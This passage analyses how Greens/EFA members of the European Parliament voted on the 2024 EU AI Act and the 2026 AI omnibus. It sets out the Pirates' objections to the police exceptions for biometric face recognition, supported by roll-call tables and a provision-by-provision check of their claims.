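# How Greens/EFA members voted on the EU AI Act in March 2024, and why the Pirates voted against it

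## How Greens/EFA members voted on 13 March 2024

On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Greens/EFA, the parliamentary group that joins Green parties with the regionalist European Free Alliance (EFA), voted 58 to 6 in favour, with no abstentions. Four of the six opponents were Pirates, members of parties that campaign on privacy and digital rights: Patrick Breyer from Germany, and Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa from Czechia. The other two, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, were French.

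This split is small but a bit odd. Nine months earlier, the group and its Pirate members had both celebrated an earlier version of the law, mainly because it banned live face recognition in public places.

### The law and the group

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a short list outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. A longer list of "high-risk" systems, used for example in hiring, education, banking and border control, remains legal but subject to requirements such as risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must respect EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training material, with further duties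 for the most powerful models. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, summarises these rules and the one that divided Greens/EFA, which bars police from identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features except in listed situations.

Members of the European Parliament sit by political group, not by country. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025), a study of roll-call votes, lists seven groups in the 2019–2024 term: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe, Greens/EFA, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) and The Left. Members who joined none of them are called "non-attached".

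Greens/EFA had 72 members at the time of the vote, most of them Greens. A handful came through the EFA, from parties that seek autonomy or independence for regions such as Catalonia, Corsica and Galicia. A few others had joined in other ways, including Ignazio Corrao, Rosa D'Amato and Piernicola Pedicini, who were elected for Italy's Five Star Movement and switched to Greens/EFA during the term.

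The Pirates sat with Greens/EFA partly because they were too few to form their own group. Parliament's rules require at least 23 members from at least seven countries, and there were four Pirates from two. Non-attached members get less speaking time and little chance to lead on a law, so a small party has good reason to join an existing group. The Greens were the established choice, since Swedish Pirates had sat with them from 2009 and a German Pirate from 2014. The two also agreed on a good deal in privacy and civil liberties. Greens/EFA even chose a Pirate, Breyer, as its shadow rapporteur, the member who negotiates a file on a group's behalf, for a closely related file, Parliament's report on the use of AI by police and courts in criminal matters.

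Belonging to the Greens/EFA group did not oblige the Pirates to vote with its majority. A group can recommend a position and put pressure on members who ignore it, but members of the European Parliament vote individually and do not have to follow instructions.

### One vote on a finished text

In March 2024 members voted on a text agreed in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. As is standard after such a deal, Parliament's negotiators brought the whole text back to the full chamber as a single amendment, Amendment 808, which replaced the earlier draft. Members could vote for it, vote against it or abstain, but they could not, for example, keep the ban on social scoring and strike out the police exceptions.

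Members can try to get around this by asking the chamber to vote on individual amendments before it votes on the deal, but this rarely works. Some tried it the same day with the European Media Freedom Act, and the chamber refused by 535 votes to 56, as the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) show. Carême was the only Greens/EFA member among the 56. The same minutes contain only one roll call on the AI Act, on Amendment 808.

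Some of the 58 members who voted yes may have disliked the police exceptions, and the 6 who voted no may still have wanted an AI law. Peksa had said in June 2023 that an AI law was clearly needed, and Kolaja said much the same on the day of the vote.

In June 2023, by contrast, Parliament was settling its own position for the negotiations, and members could vote on amendments and individual parts of the text. *Amendments* (2023), a page on HowTheyVote.eu, a website that republishes Parliament's voting records, lists 28 such votes on 14 June. Parliament then adopted the whole text that day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

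That text banned real-time biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by face, while the camera is recording. It also banned retrospective biometric identification, which is done later on stored footage, but left room for courts to authorise it. The EPP tried to restore exceptions for missing persons, serious crime and terrorist threats, but lost every one of those votes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Trilogue negotiations began the same evening.

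Both wings of Greens/EFA were pleased. The group announced in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaigners' term for scanning everyone in a public space to identify or track people. All four Pirates commented favourably in European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023). Breyer called the real-time ban a historic success for the civil rights movement, and Peksa thanked colleagues in the group for arguing for privacy.

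Even then, the Pirates had not got everything they wanted. A proposal to ban automated behavioural surveillance, software that watches how people act in public, failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) already warned that the exceptions national governments wanted would in effect remove the ban.

Press statements are weaker evidence than a roll call, since a politician can welcome a result without having voted for every part of it. But they suggest that the two sides disagreed about the text that came out of the trilogue, not about whether to have an AI law.

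The negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023, after a final round of more than 37 hours. It kept many of Parliament's bans but let police use real-time identification for certain purposes if a judge authorised it first, according to Parliament's press release at the time, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 13 February 2024 the two lead committees, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, approved the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

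Kolaja sat on the first of those committees and Breyer on the second. The Pirates declared their opposition to the deal that day in *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (European Pirates, 2024). On 13 March, before the vote, they announced again that they would vote against it.

### The roll call

Parliament records each member's choice by name in a roll-call vote. The Greens/EFA votes below are from the minutes of 13 March, with supporters grouped here by country. The minutes list only members who took part, so the number who did not vote comes from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

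| Choice | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | 58 | Germany (20): Andresen, Bloss, Bütikofer, Cavazzini, Deparnay-Grunenberg, Freund, Geese, Häusling, Herzberger-Fofana, Keller, Lagodinsky, Langensiepen, Marquardt, Neumann, Nienaß, Paulus, Reintke, Ripa, Semsrott, von Cramon-Taubadel. France (10): Alfonsi, Cormand, Delbos-Corfield, Delli, Gruffat, Massard, Roose, Satouri, Thiollet, Toussaint. Belgium (3): Bricmont, Lamberts, Matthieu. Finland (3): Alametsä, Hautala, Niinistö. Italy (3): Corrao, D'Amato, Pedicini. Netherlands (3): Eickhout, Strik, Van Sparrentak. Spain (3): Miranda, Riba i Giner, Solé. Austria (2): Vana, Waitz. Ireland (2): Cuffe, O'Sullivan. Lithuania (2): Jakeliūnas, Ropė. Sweden (2): Holmgren, Kuhnke. Denmark (1): Auken. Greece (1): Kokkalis. Luxembourg (1): Metz. Poland (1): Spurek. Portugal (1): Guerreiro |
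| Against | 6 | Biteau, Breyer, Carême, Gregorová, Kolaja, Peksa |
| Abstained | 0 | |
| Did not vote | 8 | |

Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, the group's shadow rapporteurs on the Act in the two lead committees, voted in favour. The group described the vote that day as a significant step towards ethical governance of AI (Greens/EFA (2024)). The Pirates objected that the negotiators had turned a ban on face surveillance into a set of rules for using it (European Pirates (2024)).

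Members who press the wrong button can file a correction afterwards. Parliament publishes corrections for information only, and they don't change the announced result. Two members corrected their votes on the AI Act, Dorien Rookmaker (ECR) from "for" to "against" and Monika Hohlmeier (EPP) from "for" to "abstention". No Greens/EFA member filed a correction, so there is no reason to think that any of the six voted no by accident.

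Eight Greens/EFA members did not vote. They may have been ill, travelling or in another meeting, whereas a member who abstains chooses to do so in the chamber, and the minutes record it. Statistical work sometimes merges the two. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament*, for instance, groups votes against, abstentions and missing votes as "not supporting". That may be a sensible simplification across thousands of votes, but in this one it would count 14 Greens/EFA members as not supporting the Act, when only 6 voted against it.

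Could some of the eight have stayed away on purpose, to avoid choosing between the two camps? The minutes give a fairly good answer. The roll call just before the AI Act was the final vote on the Media Freedom Act, and the one just after concerned an unrelated file. Exactly the same 64 Greens/EFA members took part in all three. Whoever was missing for the AI Act was missing for its neighbours too, which looks like ordinary absence. (It can't exclude a member who skipped the whole sitting to avoid one vote, but that seems a stretch.)

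The six did not habitually vote against their group. In a neighbouring vote, all of them backed the Media Freedom Act with their group. Alexandra Geese, the only Greens/EFA member who opposed that law, voted for the AI Act.

The EFA members who voted all supported the Act. They were the regionalists François Alfonsi (Corsica), Lydie Massard (Brittany), Diana Riba i Giner and Jordi Solé (Catalonia) and Ana Miranda (Galicia). The minutes list members by group, not by party, so party membership has to be checked name by name. The group's six opponents were four Pirates and two members elected on the French Greens' list who didn't belong to a regionalist party. Regionalism doesn't explain much here, though, since three Catalan independence politicians who sat outside any group, including Carles Puigdemont, voted against.

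Excluding the Pirates, 58 of the group's 60 voters (about 97 per cent) supported the Act, the same rate as in the EPP. Biteau and Carême were exceptions even among the group's French members, ten of whom voted in favour.

### The six among the 46

Greens/EFA supplied the fourth-largest share of the votes against. The figures below leave out the Socialists and Democrats, where nobody voted no.

| Group | Against | For | Abstained |
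|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| ECR | 8 | 38 | 13 |
| Non-attached | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Greens/EFA | 6 | 58 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 2 | 80 | 7 |
| EPP | 1 | 153 | 4 |
| ID | 1 | 41 | 11 |
| **Total** | **46** | **394** | **48** |

The Left was the only group in which most voting members opposed the Act, by 21 to 4, and it supplied nearly half of the 46 votes against. Eight national conservatives from ECR and one member of ID also voted no. Given that range of opponents, and because a roll call doesn't record members' reasons, it would be a mistake to read all 46 votes as a protest against face recognition.

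The Pirates stand out more when the votes are sorted by country. They cast three of the five Czech votes against the Act. According to HowTheyVote.eu, a quarter of the Czech members who took part voted against, compared with 7 per cent for the whole chamber. The seven French votes against came from Biteau, Carême and five members of The Left.

German members from several political groups cast 19 of the 49 abstentions. Six of the seven Renew Europe members who abstained were German (Eroglu, Glück, Hahn, Kauch, Körner and Oetjen). Only five Germans voted against, including Breyer.

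Between June 2023 and March 2024, votes for the Act rose from 499 to 523 and votes against it from 28 to 46, while abstentions fell from 93 to 49.

Greens/EFA could not have defeated the Act alone. At this stage Parliament decides by a simple majority of the votes for and against, so abstentions don't count, and the Act passed by 523 to 46. If all 64 Greens/EFA members who voted had opposed it, the 58 who supported it would have switched sides, and it would still have passed by 465 to 104. If the eight absent members had also voted against, the result would have been 465 to 112. To defeat the Act, 239 supporters would have had to switch, more than four times as many as Greens/EFA had.

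The six could therefore reject the text without risking the parts they liked, such as the ban on social scoring. A no vote by the 58 in March would not have won back the stricter police rules. Any leverage the group had over those rules was in the trilogue.

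## Why most of the group voted for the Act

Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak negotiated the Act for Greens/EFA. On 12 March 2024, the day before the vote, Lagodinsky told the chamber that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished but "better, much better, than no regulation at all". The majority's reasons have to be pieced together from Parliament's verbatim record of that debate and the statement Greens/EFA issued after the vote. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak were speaking for the group, but the other 56 members who voted for the Act may have had other reasons.

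### What the negotiators said they had won

Lagodinsky's list began with bans. One stops schools from using emotion recognition on students and employers from using it on staff, except for medical or safety reasons. This software infers feelings from a face or voice. Another ban covers what Lagodinsky called "certain instances" of predictive policing, namely predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. A third stops companies and authorities from using biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race, political opinion or sexual orientation.

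Lagodinsky also cited fundamental rights impact assessments. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private bodies, such as banks that score people's credit, must work out who could be harmed and how, and how people will oversee the systems.

Van Sparrentak talked more about people dealing with the state, and brought up the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. She told the chamber that under the Act, nobody would again be classed as a criminal or fraudster based purely on a calculation. She said people would get answers about certain government decisions, and a human would always be involved.

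Van Sparrentak also said the largest AI models would have to be "fully tested" before entering the EU. That description is generous, because developers run the tests themselves, and only for models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In the debate, she acknowledged that the requirement did not cover every model, saying she had wanted mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators.

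The environmental gains look smaller. Lagodinsky spoke of "environmental obligations", but van Sparrentak listed binding environmental standards among the things she had failed to get. The Act's environmental requirements are mostly about providing information, such as how much energy a general-purpose model consumes.

Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak both acknowledged that the Act restricted surveillance less than they had wanted. Lagodinsky said in the group's statement that protection against facial recognition "could have been more robust", and told the chamber that he would have loved a complete ban, as well as a broad ban on AI that monitors people's behaviour. Van Sparrentak had wanted stronger bans "closing every loophole". But Lagodinsky also said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible under the Act, a claim the Pirates rejected.

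Two days after the vote, Greens/EFA's *Debriefing of the March 2024 Plenary Session* (2024) repeated van Sparrentak's praise for the law. It did not mention Lagodinsky's reservation or the six votes against.

### From the gains to a yes vote

Neither negotiator set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it goes something like this:

1. The deal was stricter than the Commission's original proposal. Lagodinsky said this directly.
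2. Parliament could only accept or refuse the deal as a whole. Neither speaker said this, but it follows from the single vote on the finished text.
3. Refusing it would have lost the gains. This is also inferred, although Lagodinsky came close by comparing the law with "an AI Wild West".
4. The gains were worth more than the stricter police rules that Parliament had given up. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak both implied this by listing the shortcomings and still backing the law.

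There is good evidence that the Act improved on the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work or in schools, did not require fundamental rights impact assessments and contained no rules for general-purpose models. Lagodinsky's statement also mentioned that AI in migration control is treated as high-risk, but the proposal already did that. He said that the rules on facial recognition had improved too.

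Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who spoke for Renew Europe in the debate, gave much the same account. She said Parliament could not get national governments to accept a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, but had added important legal hurdles and improved the Commission's text. But she abstained. Her complaints were about red tape as well as civil liberties, so her vote wasn't only about surveillance, but it shows that a member could accept this account without voting for the Act.

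The third step is the most open to dispute because it depends on what would have happened if Parliament had rejected the deal. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, rejected the text in the same debate. She argued that it was better for the EU to come second than to signal to the world that snooping on citizens was acceptable. On that view, rejecting the deal would have led to a later and better law.

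Rejecting the Act might have led to stricter rules, though there is little reason to expect it. With elections due in June 2024, a rejection would probably have left the matter to the next Parliament. That Parliament would still have had to negotiate with the governments that had insisted on the police exceptions, and the bans already agreed would have been open to renegotiation.

However, Greens/EFA could not have defeated the Act alone. The argument is therefore a reason for Parliament to pass the law, and for members to support it if they think they should vote for the outcome they prefer, but it is not a case against a protest vote. It also does not settle how much weight each gain deserves, and the Pirate Marcel Kolaja weighed the gains against the losses and reached the opposite conclusion.

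### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The case for accepting the deal also depended on the gains lasting. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU rules.

The official reason, given in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, was delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that companies need to show they comply. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

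For the gains that Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak had claimed, the new timetable looks like this:

| Gain | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, some predictive policing and some biometric categorisation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models, including the largest | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
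| Fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as public benefits and migration control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, got an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

The bans and the rules for large models survived. The protections that van Sparrentak had linked to the Dutch scandal fared worse, because they rely heavily on the postponed duties, such as human oversight of a system that decides who gets benefits. The omnibus did not postpone the Act's right to an explanation, but that right only covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

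The delay also exempts more high-risk systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in autumn 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Now it and further copies of it can stay exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, a deadline already in the 2024 Act. But a benefits agency that starts using a new risk-scoring system in 2027 can now wait until then to comply, whereas the original Act would have bound it from the first day.

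The omnibus also made the impact assessments somewhat lighter. Organisations can now reuse parts of the assessments they carry out under data protection law, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, must supply a questionnaire to simplify the work. The omnibus replaced a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to "support the development" of their understanding.

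But the omnibus also added a ban on "nudifiers", tools that make fake nude or sexual images of real people. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell systems designed for this purpose, or general image generators that readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

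### How the group voted on the omnibus

Greens/EFA negotiated the omnibus while objecting to its main purpose. Van Sparrentak again represented the group in the internal market committee, and Markéta Gregorová represented it in the civil liberties committee. Gregorová had voted against the Act in 2024 and was the only one of the four Pirates re-elected that year.

The talks broke down in late April 2026 over products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Gregorová accused the EPP of putting exemptions for industry ahead of protecting women and children. Van Sparrentak warned that missing the August deadline would leave companies in a "legal vacuum".

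Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026)). Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026)).

Greens/EFA members cast 35 votes for the omnibus and 2 against, with 9 abstentions, and 7 did not vote (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). About 76 per cent of those who took part supported it, compared with 91 per cent for the Act in 2024. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against the omnibus.

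Three groups on the right (ECR, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations) cast 135 of the 174 abstentions. All three thought that the omnibus did not simplify enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The nine Greens/EFA members who abstained were probably worried instead that it weakened the Act. In the debate, their group and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and that there had been no need to reopen the Act.

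In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026), Van Sparrentak explained why 35 of them voted for it. She said that the group had turned an attempt to weaken AI rules into a win for women and children, that it had kept deregulation "to a minimum", and that industry now had clarity about when the rules would apply. Her description of the deregulation is fair if it means that the main gains of 2024 stayed in the law. It is harder to reconcile with a sixteen-month delay, especially one that lets more systems escape the duties.

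As in 2024, the group accepted a package it partly disliked for the sake of what it had won. If Parliament had rejected the Act in 2024, there would have been no high-risk duties at all. But if it had rejected the omnibus, those duties would have started on 2 August 2026, with the standards unfinished, and the nudifier ban would have failed. The 35 gave up some of the protection gained in 2024, at least for a time, in exchange for a new ban and a more orderly start.

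Gregorová did not vote against the omnibus, since HowTheyVote.eu's country totals show 17 Czech members voting for it, none against, 2 abstaining and 2 not voting. Her statements that day suggest she voted for it. In the group's press release she said she was proud of the nudifier ban, and in *Gregorová (Piráti): Nejlepší možný štít evropské ekonomiky*, on the Czech news site ParlamentníListy.cz, she said she was glad to have pushed it through. She also claimed there that making such images would no longer be possible from 2 December, but the law requires only reasonable safeguards from most providers. Her comments on the omnibus did not mention the postponed duties.

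She could have supported the omnibus without changing her mind about the 2024 Act. The omnibus added to the list of bans and left the exceptions for live face recognition by police unchanged, so voting it down would not have removed those exceptions.

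## Why the Pirates voted against

The Pirates voted against the AI Act in 2024 mainly because of its police exceptions. Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja both explained their votes publicly. For Breyer, nothing else in the law could make up for the exceptions. Kolaja listed what he liked about the Act, including rules he had negotiated himself, but concluded that the bad outweighed the good.

### Breyer's campaign for a ban

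Breyer had worked on this since at least 2021, when he represented Greens/EFA in the negotiations on Parliament's report about AI in criminal law, a political statement rather than a law. According to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, the report supported bans on AI-based predictive policing and on any police processing of biometric data, including face images, that would lead to mass surveillance in public places. Agence Europe reported that Parliament rejected amendments from some EPP members on 5 October. Breyer said afterwards that the upcoming AI Act should "implement a ban on these authoritarian tools".

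Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat and the report's lead author, spoke for the S&D group when Parliament debated the AI Act on 12 March 2024. He said that if the law had shortcomings, it was not because Parliament had failed to fight (European Parliament, 2024, verbatim record). He counted stricter safeguards on biometric identification among Parliament's successes, and voted for the Act. Two politicians who had worked on the same call for a ban therefore reached opposite conclusions about the compromise.

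In June 2023 Breyer got most of what he wanted. He celebrated the ban on real-time identification, although Parliament had narrowly rejected a ban on behavioural surveillance.

He also argued that live face recognition did not work. In European Pirates' statement on the vote, he said that it had never prevented a terrorist attack, that it discriminated against under-represented groups, and that its false alarm rate could reach 99 per cent. That figure sounds absurd, but even fairly accurate software can produce it. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, the police are looking for one of them, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one. About 99 per cent of the alarms are then false, although the software judged 99.9 per cent of the faces correctly. (Greens/EFA's 2021 press release gave the same figure as an "error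 rate", which invites the wrong reading.)

Breyer objected to exceptions because, as the example also shows, the police have to scan everybody else to find one person. In his press release on the June vote, he pointed out that there are always many people wanted by judicial warrant. He argued that if the police may scan a crowd whenever they are looking for one of them, the ban prohibits very little.

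### From a ban to an "instruction manual"

The trilogue produced exceptions of roughly this kind. In the European Pirates' statement on the day of the final vote, Breyer said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance but was instead "legitimising it". He called the Act an "instruction manual" for governments that wanted to introduce such surveillance.

His more specific claims concerned what the Act would leave governments free to do:

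- They could run live face recognition throughout public spaces.
- Police could use face recognition on stored camera footage, even for petty offences.
- Software could monitor people's behaviour in public and report anything unusual to the police.
- Authorities could use AI to classify people by race.
- Officials could use "video lie detectors", software that supposedly recognises lies from a person's face. Breyer called this technology unscientific.

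Patrick Breyer gave the most detail about stored footage. During the final stage of the negotiations, his *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* said that a publicly announced limit to serious crimes had disappeared. He said cities could now use face recognition to drive out homeless people for trespassing, citing Como in Italy, or to prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property. He added that the rules did not exclude using it on demonstrators, as had happened after the G20 summit in Hamburg. These examples are deliberately mundane, since many people who would accept face recognition to catch a terrorist would probably not accept it to catch a graffiti sprayer.

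When the lead committees approved the deal in February 2024, Breyer argued in a joint statement with Kolaja on his own website that governments could use live recognition to put any public space in Europe under permanent surveillance. His grounds were that over 6,000 people faced European arrest warrants for the offences listed in the Act. (A European arrest warrant is a request from one EU country for another to arrest someone and hand them over.) He did not explain how one led to the other, but the idea seems to be that a wanted person could be anywhere, so the authorities could always name someone to justify the cameras.

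Six thousand people is about one for every 75,000 residents of the EU. Nearly everyone the cameras scanned would therefore be of no interest to the police, which supports Breyer's complaint about mass surveillance. But the number doesn't show that the surveillance could be permanent, which depends on how much evidence the police need that a wanted person is near a particular station or square, and on how long a permission lasts.

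Breyer summed up the argument in the chamber on 12 March with the slogan "one person wanted, everyone watched" (German: "einer gesucht, alle überwacht"). He asked members to imagine a Europe where they might be arrested at any time because software had mistaken them for someone else. He also attacked politicians who wanted such surveillance, naming Friedrich Merz, then leader of Germany's Christian Democrats.

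Breyer spoke in the "catch-the-eye" slot, not on behalf of Greens/EFA. In this slot, a few minutes at the end of a debate, the chair calls on members who ask for the floor. Far more members asked than time allowed, and Breyer was one of five who got to speak.

Breyer's case depends a good deal on distrust of governments. His statements mentioned "illiberal governments such as Hungary's", which would have the same powers as a democratic government that might use the exceptions sparingly. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independence politician who belonged to no group and also voted against the Act, took the argument further by telling the chamber that Spain had spied on Catalans with Pegasus, a program that secretly reads people's phones, and that the EU institutions had been indifferent. She asked why anyone should believe that governments wanted the exceptions in good faith. She also doubted that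 the rule of law and the separation of powers in the EU were robust enough for AI-powered surveillance and, if she was right, requiring a judge's permission is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

Human rights groups read the deal in much the same way. Mher Hakobyan, an adviser on AI at Amnesty International, said that the EU institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". Three weeks after the vote, a coalition of digital rights, human rights and social justice groups issued a joint statement titled *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024). These criticisms show that Breyer's reading wasn't limited to his party, but they are weaker support for his vote, since an organisation can criticise a law without wanting Parliament to reject it.

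### Kolaja's weighing

Marcel Kolaja had worked on some of the Act's benefits himself. He had written the opinion of Parliament's Culture and Education Committee on the law, which is formal advice to the committees in charge, and had negotiated rules for "e-proctoring", software that watches students during online exams for signs of cheating. He said a badly trained program could mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating, and that such software could also wrongly accuse students with disabilities or dark skin.

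The Act lists e-proctoring as high-risk rather than banning it. Kolaja also welcomed the ban on social scoring. The February statement credited the Pirates with protecting fundamental rights and privacy "to a huge extent", but a few paragraphs later it included Breyer's warning of a "dystopian future".

Kolaja weighed these gains against the rules on biometric cameras, which can record "who has been where, when, and with whom". He said the Act should have banned the cameras but instead "explicitly legalises" them. He blamed national governments for adding this part and concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives".

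Kolaja weighed the law's gains against its losses, so in principle a larger gain or a smaller loss could have changed his conclusion. Breyer's reason was of a different kind. He said that, important as it was to regulate AI, defending democracy against a surveillance state was "not negotiable", which means nothing else in the law could compensate for failing to do so. If the negotiators had also won mandatory testing for every large AI model, as van Sparrentak had wanted, Kolaja would have had one more point in the law's favour, but Breyer would have had no reason to reconsider.

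The 2026 omnibus delays the high-risk duties, including those for e-proctoring software. One of the gains Kolaja valued most therefore arrives late, which makes the original bargain look worse. The delay doesn't affect Breyer's argument.

The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Kolaja also called the biometric rules an invasion of privacy "that Pirates will never raise a hand for", which sounds like a refusal to compromise. Perhaps he weighed the Act as a whole but gave the police rules so much weight that no realistic gain could have offset them. His earlier comments fit that reading. In June 2023 he had praised the planned bans on social scoring and emotion recognition, and both survived the trilogue, although the ban on emotion recognition covered only workplaces and education. The treatment of face recognition had changed most.

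The loss of the ban on live face recognition can explain why Breyer turned against the law, but not every complaint he made in 2024 can. He also objected to behavioural surveillance, which Parliament had already declined to ban in June 2023, when he was celebrating.

### What the other four opponents said

The joint announcement that Pirate members would vote against the Act also covered the other two Pirates, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. No separate explanation from either of them for the March 2024 vote has been found. Their comments from June 2023 cover only what they liked about the earlier text. Gregorová, who later negotiated the omnibus for the group, called that text "an important starting point for further work" and did not mention face recognition.

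Peksa singled out a ban on using cameras to recognise people's "behaviour" in public, which he called "so-called biometric recognition". The behavioural ban had failed that day, so he probably meant the ban on identifying people. He also welcomed rules on measuring the carbon footprint of AI systems. A reasonable guess is that Peksa voted no because the identification ban had been removed, but he may have had other reasons too.

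There is even less evidence of why the two French members, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, voted against the act. Neither spoke in the debate on 12 March or added a written statement to its record, and the roll call in the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) lists names without reasons. Members could also explain their votes on 13 March, and Parliament's index for the file lists some of these explanations, but none by Biteau or Carême has been found. Voting the same way as the Pirates is not evidence that they shared the Pirates' objections.

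No account has turned up of how Greens/EFA discussed the deal internally, so it is unclear whether the six tried to persuade their colleagues or whether the group pressured them.

### Would rejecting the Act have banned the technology?

The main objection to the Pirates' position is that rejecting the Act would have left Europe without the Act's new limits on face recognition. National law and existing data protection rules would have continued to govern police use. Lagodinsky made this point more generally when he told the chamber that the law was much better than no regulation at all.

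Breyer and Kolaja did not directly answer this objection in their statements on the final vote. Kateřina Konečná of The Left came close to arguing that Europe should wait for a better law, but neither of them argued this. Breyer's phrase "instruction manual" comes closest to a reply. He had explained the idea in June 2023, when he said that governments use such exceptions to legitimise new mass surveillance laws.

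On this view, a law full of conditions can lead to more surveillance than no law. A government that wants face recognition cameras can copy the Act's permitted purposes and procedures and tell critics that the EU has approved them, instead of having to design the rules itself and defend them as its own. Breyer's reply to Lagodinsky is plausible, but it was a prediction, because he named no government that had done this.

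Kolaja's argument relies on that prediction more than Breyer's does. His claim that the negatives outweigh the positives depends on what the Act is compared with. The police exceptions were clearly a loss compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, but that text was no longer on offer. Compared with having no Act, they are a loss only if they make surveillance easier or more acceptable than it would otherwise have been.

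Even if Breyer accepted the whole objection, he could have refused to endorse the exceptions by abstaining, as Svenja Hahn did. A vote against the Act was a vote for all of it to fail, including the ban on social scoring. To defend that vote by its outcome, rather than as a protest, Breyer too has to show that the Act would make surveillance worse.

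## Does the Act permit biometric surveillance?

The AI Act permits some biometric surveillance. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for certain purposes, with approval from a court or independent authority, and only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. The rules for stored footage are much looser. Breyer was right that several of the technologies he named would stay legal, but he exaggerated how freely police could use live face recognition.

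| Breyer's claim | Main provisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can introduce "ubiquitous" live face surveillance | Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2)–(5) | Overstated |
| 6,000 wanted people could justify permanent surveillance of any public space | Article 5(3) | Overstated |
| Police can use face recognition on stored footage even for petty offences | Article 26(10) | Accurate |
| Software can monitor people's behaviour in public | No ban in Article 5 | Accurate |
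| Authorities can classify people by race | Article 5(1)(g) | Partly accurate |
| Officials can use "video lie detectors" | Article 5(1)(f) and Annex III | Accurate |
| The Act "legitimises" biometric mass surveillance | Articles 5(5) and 26(10) | Partly accurate |

### Live face recognition

Article 5 bans police from identifying people in real time in public places unless this is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

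- finding missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, if the country's maximum sentence for the offence is at least four years

The list of crimes in Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking, but not theft or graffiti. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, but this can include minor cases because the suspect's own likely sentence doesn't matter. In Germany, where ordinary drug dealing carries up to five years, a small-time dealer could meet the threshold.

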